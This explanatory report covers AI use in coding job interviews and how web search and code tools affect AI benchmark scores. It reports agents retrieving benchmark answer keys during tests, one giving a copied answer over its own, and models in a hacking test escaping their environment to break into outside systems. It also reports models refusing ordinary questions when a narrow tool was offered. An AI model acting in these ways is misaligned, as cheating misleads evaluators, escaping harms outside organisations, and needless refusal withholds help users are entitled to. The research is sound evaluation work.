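Google started a similar pilot in May 2026 for some junior and mid-level jobs in the United States. Candidates read, debug and improve existing code with the help of Google's Gemini model. Interviewers also grade "AI fluency" directly, including how candidates write prompts and check the answers, according to Exponent and Shibu's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (2026). By October the format was still a pilot but had reached a large part of the company, according to *Google разрешила использовать ИИ на технических собеседованиях*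 (2026), a Russian report on Google's internal documents.

An applicant for a management job at Google told Exponent that he was given nearly the same task without AI. He had 45 minutes to fix more than 200 lines of broken code in a plain document, and he could not run the program. Some of the bugs were syntax errors, which an assistant would probably find in seconds. With Gemini available, more of the difficulty is in judging whether its diagnosis is right.

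Other employers still ban, restrict or discourage AI in interviews. In early 2026, Financial Express' *Tech hiring split over use of AI tools in coding interviews* reported that Amazon had a blanket ban, which it said kept the competition fair. The software company Intuit encourages its programmers in India to use AI at work but restricts it in interviews because it wants to see how candidates think for themselves. Gnani AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, discourages AI in interviews for junior jobs and allows some for senior ones, whereas Google began by allowing it for junior and mid-level applicants.

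Bans on AI in job interviews are fairly common. Demir (2026), in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, cites a CoderPad survey in which 34% of hiring leaders said they didn't allow AI in interviews and assessments. CoderPad sells the software that Meta uses for its new interview, and Demir warns against treating the figure as precise.

### Is the new interview more like the job?

Meta told its staff that it would let candidates use AI in some job interviews because the new format is "more representative of the developer environment that our future employees will work in" and makes cheating with AI less effective. 404 Media first reported the internal message, which TechRadar quotes in *Meta says it will let candidates use AI in some job interviews*.

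The first claim is partly true. Reading unfamiliar code and checking an assistant's work are both much closer to the job than solving a puzzle from scratch. But programmers increasingly use assistants that edit files directly, which Meta's assistant can't do. The candidate also still has one hour and has to keep talking while a stranger watches. Several candidates told King that keeping up the conversation while working with the assistant was harder than the programming.

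The assistant may also be weaker than the one a candidate would have at work. Some candidates said it missed bugs or made mistakes on problems that the same model handled easily in practice, and they suspect that Meta instructs it to hold back. Others noticed no difference, and one said the assistant pointed out a bug without being asked. If Meta does weaken the assistant, candidates have more to do themselves, but the interview is less realistic.

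The assistance gain from the same AI tool may be larger in an interview than on the job. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring*, a director at a British digital agency says that interview problems have to need little background, and that AI tools are much better at such problems than at everyday work. If he is right, an interview with AI could overstate how well someone will work with AI on the job. The tools have improved a lot, but Hume describes something similar in 2026. His team's remaining work is mostly hard debugging, system design and checking that systems work correctly, and he finds these difficult to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background.

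### Does permission stop cheating?

For a candidate who is willing to break the rules, the benefit is

advantage of cheating = score with secret help − score with permitted help.

Under a ban, this equals the whole gain from assistance. If the employer provides an assistant as good as the one on the candidate's second screen, it falls to about zero, so Meta's second reason holds in that case. If the permitted assistant is weaker than the secret one, it is still positive. The round without AI remains as vulnerable to secret assistance as before.

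Allowing AI assistants also doesn't solve the problem of leaked questions. An insider who spoke to King estimated that Meta uses about nine problems, and King's guide lists several of them.

Another defence is to ask about the code. An engineering manager told The Pragmatic Engineer that he couldn't be sure whether a submission came from the candidate, a model or both. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that interviewers at large technology companies described asking why a candidate made a choice, what a particular line does and what would happen without it. A candidate who can't explain her working solution may not have written it, or she may be nervous. These reports are anecdotes, so we can't use them to estimate how often candidates fail to explain their code or how often interviewers guess wrong.

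Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Four Years of GenAI*, surveyed 24 people who hire programmers in ten countries and found many moving towards live interviews and open-ended tasks that are harder to delegate to a model. Respondents were split on whether they preferred candidates who showed skill with AI. The sample is small and came largely through professional networks, so the survey is better evidence that employers disagree than of how many hold each view.

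### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic has the best-documented case of a test that allowed AI and stopped working. In early 2024, Hume's team began asking applicants to make a program run faster on a simulated computer chip. The score is the number of clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) the finished program needs, so lower is better. Applicants had four hours to work at home in their own editor. Anthropic normally asks people to do take-home tests without AI, but it allowed AI on this one because Hume expected a long problem to be hard for a model to complete alone.

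More than 1,000 people have taken the test. By May 2025, over half the applicants would have scored better by giving the whole task to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude write and run code by itself. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all applicants within the four-hour limit.

Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version of the test there. He also cut the time limit from four hours to two, mainly because four-hour tests were hard to schedule. This version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in less than an hour and then stopped, as most people do, at what looked like a hard limit on how fast the chip could move data. When Hume told the model what score was possible, it found a way past the limit, and after two hours it had matched the best human result for that time. The person who set that result had used Claude 4 heavily.

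Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because he thought people should be able to distinguish themselves with the tools they would have at work. Others suggested requiring applicants to do much better than Claude alone. He worried that applicants would spend half of their two hours reading the problem while Claude got well ahead of them, so their best strategy might be to watch Claude work.

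He first tried a new problem based on some of his hardest real work. Opus 4.5 solved it once he gave it more time to think. He thinks this was because engineers have already written so much about such problems. The third version, inspired by a series of programming games, consists of puzzles that use a tiny and very unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried on it, and his colleagues could still beat the model on the full set of puzzles. Applicants get no debugging tools, so they have to decide whether to ask a model to build one.

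To do this, Hume made the test much less like the job, and he writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." But the model had caught up with people only within the time limit. When time was unlimited, the best human solution to the original problem was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced by January 2026, including in a run of 11.5 hours.

### What a score means when the tool can pass alone

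In a made-up example, three applicants would score 50, 70 and 90 alone, and each submits the better of her own work and the tool's.

| Applicant | Own work | With a tool that scores 80 | With a tool that scores 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 95 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 95 |

With the weaker tool, the test still identifies C but can't separate A from B, which is roughly the situation Anthropic faced with Opus 4. With the stronger tool, the test can't separate any of the candidates.

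People can also improve on what the tool produces, so a fuller description is

S = max(P, T) + c,

where P is the person's score alone, T is the tool's score alone and c is what she adds by working with it. Once T is higher than everyone's P, only c and luck can separate the applicants. What Hume did when Opus 4.5 stalled is a good example of c. He knew that a better score was possible, and telling the model so was enough to get it moving again. That kind of knowledge is worth a lot to an employer, but a two-hour test gives people few chances to show it.

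The formula works only if everyone knows when to hand the work to the tool, and many people don't. If B does the test herself out of pride, she scores 70 and ranks below A, who understood less but submitted the tool's answers and scored 80. B's lower score might reflect bad judgement about the tool, or only a different guess about what the employer wanted to see. An employer could still defend ranking A first if the job consisted of tasks like the test, but it would then have little need to hire either candidate, because the tool scores 80 on its own.

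Anthropic dealt with this by choosing tasks on which T is low, and it may have to choose new ones as models improve. Meta's interviewers grade how the candidate explains and checks the code, which can still distinguish candidates when the assistant has written every line. However, these grades depend more on the interviewer's judgement than a count of clock cycles does. An unaided round measures P, but it doesn't show how much a candidate adds to a tool that is better than she is.

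### How well interviews predict job performance

Researchers usually check a hiring method by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance at work. They express the result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. If the correlation is 0.4, applicants who score one standard deviation above average in the interview will, on average, perform 0.4 standard deviations above average in the job.

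In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the results of their 2022 reanalysis with a widely cited summary from 1998. In a structured interview, employers ask all candidates the same questions and score the answers by a common standard. A work sample is a piece of the job. The last column converts each revised correlation into the share of above-average scorers who would also be above average in the job, assuming scores and job performance both follow a bell curve. Choosing at random would give 50%.

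| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Above average in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

The estimates fell largely because earlier researchers had made too large a statistical correction. Employers usually hire people who scored well, so a study of those people covers only a narrow range of scores, which makes a test look less predictive than it is. Earlier researchers adjusted for this. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had usually chosen them by other means, so their range of scores was often hardly narrower than that of applicants.

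Interviews of the same type also vary widely around these averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of the estimated correlations range from 0.18 to 0.66, so a badly designed one can predict less well than an average unstructured one. Meta has common grading criteria, which should reduce this variation, but its interviewers reportedly differ on whether candidates may use AI to fix the bug, so two candidates could get the same grade even though only one was allowed to use AI.

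Methods tied to a particular job predicted performance best overall in the reanalysis, which gives some, though not strong, support to Meta's argument from likeness. Work samples, the most lifelike method in the table, predicted performance less well on average than structured interviews. None of these figures comes from interviews in which candidates could use AI assistants.

No published study yet seems to compare scores from AI-assisted interviews with later performance. Romaniuk proposes an assessment built from a team's real tasks, with the usual tools allowed, but presents it as a design that still needs to be evaluated. Hume says Anthropic's original test was predictive, and describes a top scorer who soon found a workaround for a fault that was blocking a launch. He also says early scores on the new version correlate well with the quality of applicants' past work. He gives no figures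 for either claim, and the company can't observe how the people it rejected would have performed.

A proper study would interview each applicant both with and without an AI assistant, hide the results from the managers who later rate them, and hire some people who did badly in one or the other. Few employers would agree to hire people who did badly. Performance ratings also take about a year to collect, and the second version of Anthropic's hiring test lasted only a few months before a new model matched its best applicants.

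## Web search in tests of AI models

Turning off web search for a closed-book test of a language model doesn't remove the traces of training text in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers train language models on much of the public web, including many of the textbooks and reference works that people can't use in a closed-book exam.

A model can answer a closed-book question correctly by reasoning, by recalling a fact from ordinary training text, or by recalling the test itself if it was trained on it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving these questions zero credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed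 the ranking. This correction is harsh, because a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised.

Researchers call this kind of leak contamination, and it can happen even when the model hasn't seen the test's own text. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports. Nobody has leaked the questions, but the model may have trained on the reports. The model may also have to predict, from old evidence, which gene causes a disease, when its training data already includes the discovery. Or a new arithmetic problem may follow such a familiar pattern that the model solves it but fails when the names and numbers are changed.

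Angulo and colleagues count earlier access as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score without using the ability the test claims to measure. Remembering the case reports is legitimate in a test of medical knowledge, but it is irrelevant easiness, in Messick's sense, in a test of working out the responsible gene from a patient's data.

### How a search agent works

A search agent is a model in a harness that lets it search the web repeatedly before it answers. The harness usually offers two operations, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, call search and visit. A question reproduced by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, shows how they fit together. It asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that covers cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of its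 three co-authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another has a PhD. An agent might proceed like this:

1. The model picks a clue and writes a query, perhaps about the science and cultural history of fermented food.
2. The search engine returns a list of pages with a short extract from each.
3. The model chooses a page, and the harness fetches its text and adds it to the context window.
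4. The model compares the page with the clues and revises its hypothesis. If fermentation leads nowhere, it might try bread.
5. After finding a publication on bread-making, it looks up the authors to check the remaining clues, and then answers.

Steps 1 to 4 may repeat dozens of times. If the agent uses up its budget before answering, the harness may prompt it to answer with what it has found.

The result depends heavily on the search engine. Chen and colleagues measured this by having every model search the same 100,195 documents to answer 830 questions. They compared a classic keyword method with a newer one that looks for documents similar in meaning to the query. All four models in the table date from 2025.

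| Model | No search | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |

The assistance gain for Claude Opus 4 is 13 points with one search method and 34 with the other. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures with search came from not finding the right text. In the main experiment, the model saw only about the first 400 words of each document. Adding a tool for opening the whole document raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

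### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

The best-known benchmark that developers report in both conditions is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions on more than a hundred subjects. Its makers wanted questions that "cannot be quickly answered by internet retrieval" (quoted in Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam*, 2026). When the exam launched in early 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%.

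Later that year, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with web access, according to Wang and colleagues. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of the evaluation.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Share of the missing points gained |
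|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 points | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points | 18% |

The later model gained fewer points, but the two gains are almost the same as a share of the points still available. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two companies used different tools and harnesses.

Search alone may not explain the gain for Mythos Preview. The model could also run code. The harness used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, so that the model could continue up to a total of three million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. Another Claude model read the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found answers in such sources, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. Mythos Preview might have answered some of those questions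 correctly without help, so marking them wrong could make the gain look slightly too small.

Many recent scores with tools are reported without a score for the same model without tools. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools. Subtracting Mythos Preview's unaided score from either would mix the effect of the tools with the difference between two models. The same problem arises when Wang and colleagues compare Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% with tools to the unaided score of the less powerful Grok 4.

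The exam may also be a poor test of searching. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks of this kind do not measure how well a model finds and uses information, and advises evaluators to prefer tests written for search agents.

### What models remember in a test of searching

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, is such a test. It has 1,266 questions like the one about bread-making, with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's makers confirmed that ChatGPT couldn't solve the questions with or without browsing, and neither could an early version of OpenAI's search agent, Deep Research.

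By May 2026, models could answer many BrowseComp questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a paper that also introduces a new benchmark, reports that six models scored between 20.4% and 44.5% on BrowseComp in closed-book tests, without web search.

These figures are pass@4 scores. The model makes four separate attempts at each question, and the question counts as solved if at least one of them is correct. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, then

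pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

Under pass@4, a question that the model gets right 20% of the time has a 59% chance of being solved at least once in four attempts. The best closed-book score, 44.5%, can therefore overstate how often a user who asks once will get a correct answer. The average for a single attempt could be as low as 11.1%, if the model got each solved question right only once in four tries. Another common measure, avg@4, is the average over the four attempts. Subtracting a pass@4 score without tools from an avg@4 score with tools would understate the gain from tools.

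Two Chinese models show why the closed-book score matters.

| Test and measure | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp without tools, pass@4 | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| Gain from tools | 28.5 points | 49.4 points |
| BrowseComp with tools, pass@4 | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| BrowseComp with tools, avg@4 | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| LiveBrowseComp with tools, avg@4 | 28.0% | 38.3% |

With tools, MiniMax and DeepSeek score about the same on BrowseComp, but much more of MiniMax's score came from memory, while DeepSeek gained far more from searching. On the new benchmark, where memory is almost useless, DeepSeek leads by 10.3 points.

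The test set-up may explain part of the contrast. In the closed-book condition, the researchers turned off DeepSeek's thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, but didn't change MiniMax's setting. With thinking on, DeepSeek might have scored more than 20.4% without tools, which would make its gain from searching smaller. This doesn't affect the last row of the table.

#### Searching when the evidence is missing

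*LiveBrowseComp* also reports a test using the fixed collection from Chen and colleagues, in which people had labelled the documents that support each answer. The researchers removed all of those documents from the search index, so the six models tested could search as usual but find only irrelevant or misleading documents. Searching this index lowered their average pass@4 score from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%, and MiniMax's score from 44.5% to 8.0%.

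The paper's explanation is that agents largely guess an answer from memory and then use the web to confirm it. If they can't confirm the guess, they drop it, even if it was right. The search records partly fit this explanation. More than half of the queries contained a key idea that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in any document. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

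However, the closed-book instructions were to make a best guess when uncertain, whereas the standard instructions for the search agents were to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that searches thoroughly, finds nothing and declines to guess has followed its instructions but scores zero. Some of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% may be due to agents declining to guess, but the scores don't show how much.

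Searching to confirm a guess can be reasonable, as when a physician suspects a rare disease and looks it up. It becomes a problem when someone reads a BrowseComp score as a measure of how well an agent finds things it doesn't already know.

#### Questions about recent facts

The new benchmark, LiveBrowseComp, has 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built it. They took these facts from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes, and left out widely covered events. Three people then tried to solve each question by searching the web, and the researchers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Checkers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded a question if they found enough.

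No model scored above 2% closed-book. With search, the 11 models tested averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop ranged from 13.8 points for the older DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 points for ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave both benchmarks to people who had not written any of the questions. These people had to work on a question for at least two hours before giving up, and they solved 30% of the questions on BrowseComp and 31% on LiveBrowseComp. The paper concludes that the models scored lower on the new questions because they lost their memory advantage. This is probably the main reason, but questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. All the models also used the same search service, and if it covered recent, obscure pages poorly, that would also have lowered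 their scores.

The paper also claims that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on the new questions, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, while GPT-5.4, Seed 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the top three places on both benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between BrowseComp and a Chinese-language counterpart was higher, at 0.87, but the difference isn't large for 11 models.

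### When an agent finds the answer key

Web access also lets a model cheat by finding the test's own questions or answers online during the test. Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI named this problem search-time contamination in August 2025, after noticing that agents sometimes retrieved copies of benchmarks from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of Humanity's Last Exam, and gave the one it had found.

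Their detection method was to record the address of every page an agent retrieved and flag the question if an address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the benchmark. The method flagged about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam for three agents from the search company Perplexity. Agents built on Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

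Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is about half a point (0.034 × 15), which matters only when the leading models have very close scores.

An address is weak evidence, though. A page on Hugging Face may not show the answer, and the answer may be on a homework site that the filter doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish three grades of contamination:

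- **Metadata leakage:** the search results include addresses that point to the benchmark or to a site that commonly hosts such material. A program detects this by matching the addresses against a list of patterns.
- **Question-context leakage:** a page the agent opens contains the question's wording or its source, without the answer. The program finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
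- **Explicit answer leakage:** the page contains the question and the correct answer. A language model reads the page and decides. On one benchmark, it found 83% of the cases that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

Wang and colleagues applied this to an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. The two milder grades had no consistent effect on accuracy, but finding the answer had a large one. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, the agent's current answer was correct 7.7% of the time just before it found the answer online and 89.7% of the time just after. They counted "no answer yet" as wrong, which lowers the first figure, but the jump is still hard to explain by anything other than finding the answer.

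The evidence on how much contamination raises a benchmark score is less solid. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4%, based on 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 with no sign of contamination. The difference measures inflation only if contaminated and clean questions are equally hard, which the researchers say they assume.

Their results give some reason to doubt the assumption about difficulty. On MedQA, the agent did worse on questions with metadata leakage (88.0%) than on those without (92.8%). Harder questions may take more searches, which would give the agent more chances to come across a benchmark site. In the set of 149, only three questions had explicit answer leakage. The agent got all three right, and leaving them out lowers its score to 23.3%, a drop of 1.5 points instead of 4. With so few questions, chance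 could also explain much of the difference. Han and colleagues avoided the assumption by running the same questions with and without the site.

A high rate of leakage can also have little effect on scores. Gemini Deep Research, Google's search agent, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could answer almost all the questions without those pages.

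### Keeping the answers out of reach

Blocking websites changes the agent's working conditions least, because the rest of the web stays available. But someone has to know what to block. Benchmark makers often restrict access to their datasets or add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the dataset and keep it out of training. Han and colleagues found that other people had uploaded unrestricted copies, and that some had removed the canary string. Blocking a whole site also removes its legitimate content, which an agent might need in real use.

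Some evaluators use a date filter instead, to limit the agent to pages from before the benchmark existed or before the event it has to predict. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested such filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using forecasting questions about events that had already happened. Google's filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cut-off for 71% of questions, and pages that revealed the answer outright for 41%. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

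With a fixed document collection, evaluators know exactly what the agent could have found, and others can repeat the test later under the same conditions. But the agent no longer faces the live web's interactive pages, videos and constant changes. The collection from Chen and colleagues covers only 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, mainly because they couldn't gather complete evidence for the rest. GPT-5 scored 70.1% with the better search method on this collection and 59.9% with Google's search engine, so a score from a fixed collection may overstate how well the same model will do on the open web. GPT-5 also scored 26.2% without any search, so a fixed collection doesn't stop a model from answering some questions from memory.

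This remedy works only if the agent has no other way to reach the internet. Angulo and colleagues discuss an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Investigators disagree about whether the models reached an answer key in those systems.

Keeping test questions private doesn't require restricting the agent's tools or web access, but Angulo and colleagues argue that it only prevents the model from training on the questions themselves. The model may still have trained on the documents behind them. An agent can also find answers in source documents when it searches. The medical search agent Valyu, which appears to rely on curated sources such as the research database PubMed, found no leaked answers for MedQA but found them 78% of the time on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.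 Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors, which is a serious drawback given how often people disagreed with the answer keys that Ying and colleagues examined.

Fresh questions are the best way to prevent models from answering from memory, as the closed-book scores below 2% on LiveBrowseComp show. They are expensive, because people have to write and check each one, and they don't stay fresh. LiveBrowseComp is on Hugging Face, where later agents may find it and later models may train on it. Lower scores on new questions also don't prove that a model had memorised the old ones. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues found that the way researchers write questions strongly affects the pattern of scores before and after a model's training data ends, even when the source material is the same.

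A test that uses only recent, obscure facts also doesn't reflect how most people use a search agent. Someone who asks about a drug interaction or a point of company law usually wants an answer that has been on the web for years. The model's memory can help it choose a good query and notice when a page is wrong, and a test of recent facts removes much of that help by design.

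## Calculators, code execution and tools that are not needed

A calculator can't look up the answer to a test question, as a search engine sometimes can, but it can change what the question measures. Suppose a mathematics test asks what a school will pay for 37 tickets at $14.85 each, with 12% off the tickets and a booking fee of $25. The student has to see that the discount applies to the tickets and not to the fee, which gives

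37 × 14.85 × 0.88 + 25 = $508.52.

Without a calculator, she can go wrong by misreading the discount or by multiplying incorrectly. A calculator mostly removes the risk of multiplication errors. If she also takes 12% off the fee, she will still get the wrong answer, $505.52, even though the calculator does the arithmetic correctly. With a calculator, the question measures whether she can set up the problem, which is probably what an examiner interested in mathematical reasoning wanted.

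Another question may no longer test the intended skill when a calculator is allowed, such as "Which is larger, 17/23 or 14/19?" Without a calculator, a student needs a method for comparing fractions, such as comparing 17 × 19 = 323 with 14 × 23 = 322. With a calculator, she can divide twice and compare 0.739 with 0.737 without knowing any such method.

### Calculators in school tests

Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, examined SAT questions that became unsuitable because they measured quite different skills once students had a calculator. They also found a problem with how test makers compare students who take different editions of a test, which is to give both groups some of the same questions, called an anchor. If only one group has calculators for the anchor, it will look more able than it is, so both groups have to answer the anchor under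 the same rules.

It is hard to guess which questions a calculator will affect. Bridgeman and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 70 SAT questions to students from 275 high schools and let a random half use calculators. The calculators helped on some questions, made no difference on others and lowered scores on the rest, with effects on both easy and difficult questions. They also made some questions better measures of mathematical reasoning and others worse. Students who regularly used calculators in class tests gained more than the others, so scores with a calculator partly reflected practice using one.

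Allowing calculators can have little effect on overall test results if few questions depend on arithmetic. *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use on the Advanced Placement Calculus Examinations* found a substantial improvement on only 3 of the 40 questions in the first section of these American exams. Students' results on that section were also less consistent from question to question with calculators. For the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions* (Bridgeman, Cline and Levin, 2008) estimated that calculators would raise the share of test-takers answering the affected questions correctly by about four percentage points, and that most questions would need no adjustment.

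After the GRE introduced an on-screen calculator, *Calculator Use on the GRE revised General Test Quantitative Reasoning Measure* (Attali, 2014) found that on most questions, people who used it were more likely to be right than people of similar ability who didn't. This doesn't prove that the calculator helped them, because some people may not open it until they have worked out how to solve the problem and have something to calculate.

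The SAT dropped its no-calculator section when it moved from paper to computers. Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, reported that students would be able to use a calculator throughout the mathematics section.

Schools also want to know whether relying on calculators makes students worse at mathematics without them. Ellington's dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), combined the findings of 53 studies. A 2003 journal article based on it reported that students improved at both calculation and problem solving when they had calculators in lessons and in the test. When they had them in lessons but not in the test, the results were mixed, but the calculators didn't hold students back. In the terms of Salomon and colleagues, the first result is an effect *with* the calculator and the second is an effect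 *of* it.

### How a model uses code

A language model with a code tool can do much more than one with only a calculator. It writes a short program, usually in Python. The harness runs the program in a closed environment and adds the output to the context window. The model then answers or writes another program. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and can fix the mistake.

For example, how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 7 and have digits that add up to 10? A mathematician might notice that any number whose digits add up to 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9. Only 16 multiples of 7 in the range leave that remainder, starting with 28, 91 and 154, and 10 of them have the right digit sum. A model with Python can skip this reasoning and get the same answer with a three-line program that tests all 999 numbers.

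One of the main uses of code in mathematics tests is enumeration, or trying every case. Another is exact arithmetic, because a model can get a digit wrong when it writes out a long multiplication as text. Code can also check an answer the model reached by reasoning, for instance by substituting a solution into the original equation.

The program can still be wrong in the same way as the student's sum. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to calculate a percentage from a chart of mobile network revenue. The model mistook the revenue from 4G networks, 540, for the total and wrote a program that divided by it. The program ran without an error. Another version of the model first added up the revenue from all four generations of network and divided by that total, 815. Its program also ran without an error and gave the right answer, 92.02%.

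### A mathematics contest with and without Python

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong secondary-school students, who may not use calculators. There are two papers a year, each with 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can fairly often solve a problem by trying cases.

*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, published in April 2025, reported scores with and without tools. On that year's AIME, o4-mini scored 92.7% without tools and 99.5% with Python, and o3 scored 88.9% and 98.4%. OpenAI warned readers not to compare the Python scores with those of models without tools.

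The gains are 6.8 points for o4-mini and 9.5 for o3, or about two and three problems out of 30. They look larger as a share of the points each model had left to gain, at 93% and 86%. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools gave Grok 4 and Claude Mythos Preview only 18% of the points they were missing. That exam draws on expert knowledge, which a program usually can't supply.

The warning is sensible because the two scores measure somewhat different abilities. Without tools, the model has to find a method it can carry out in text, as a contestant does on paper. With Python, it may only have to describe the problem precisely enough for a computer to search the possibilities. That is a useful skill, but many contest problems are hard only because people can't try thousands of cases.

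Scores without tools soon came so close to the maximum that code execution could add little. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on the same problems without tools and 100% with code execution.

### Offering a tool that nobody needs

The tool was useful in these examples, but users may also ask questions that don't require it. For example, a weather service's assistant may have a tool that looks up current conditions, and some users will ask it general questions about weather. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tool affects the answers to such questions.

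Researchers wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, with one tool for each subject. One question in each pair needed the tool, such as "What is the current weather in Paris?" The other needed only general knowledge of the same subject, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. They asked six models this second question without the tool and then with it, leaving the models free to use the tool or ignore it.

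The models answered 98.2% of the general questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it, an assistance gain of −34.7 points. The last column of the table gives the results with an added instruction explaining that the tool was optional.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool offered | Used the tool | Correct with the tool and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
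| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Bad tool calls can't explain most of the fall for Flash-Lite. It used the tool on only 7.8% of questions, so it must have got at least two-thirds of all questions wrong without calling the tool. In one case, it correctly named an anemometer when it had no tool, but with the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama, by contrast, used the tool on most questions, and unnecessary calls probably caused many of its mistakes.

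Paturi and colleagues think some models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may discuss. The results by subject fit this explanation fairly well. When the tool calculated definite integrals and the question asked for an indefinite one, a closely related task, the median model got only 37% right. The median was 91% on questions about units of measurement, although the tool there, a unit converter, was also closely related to the subject.

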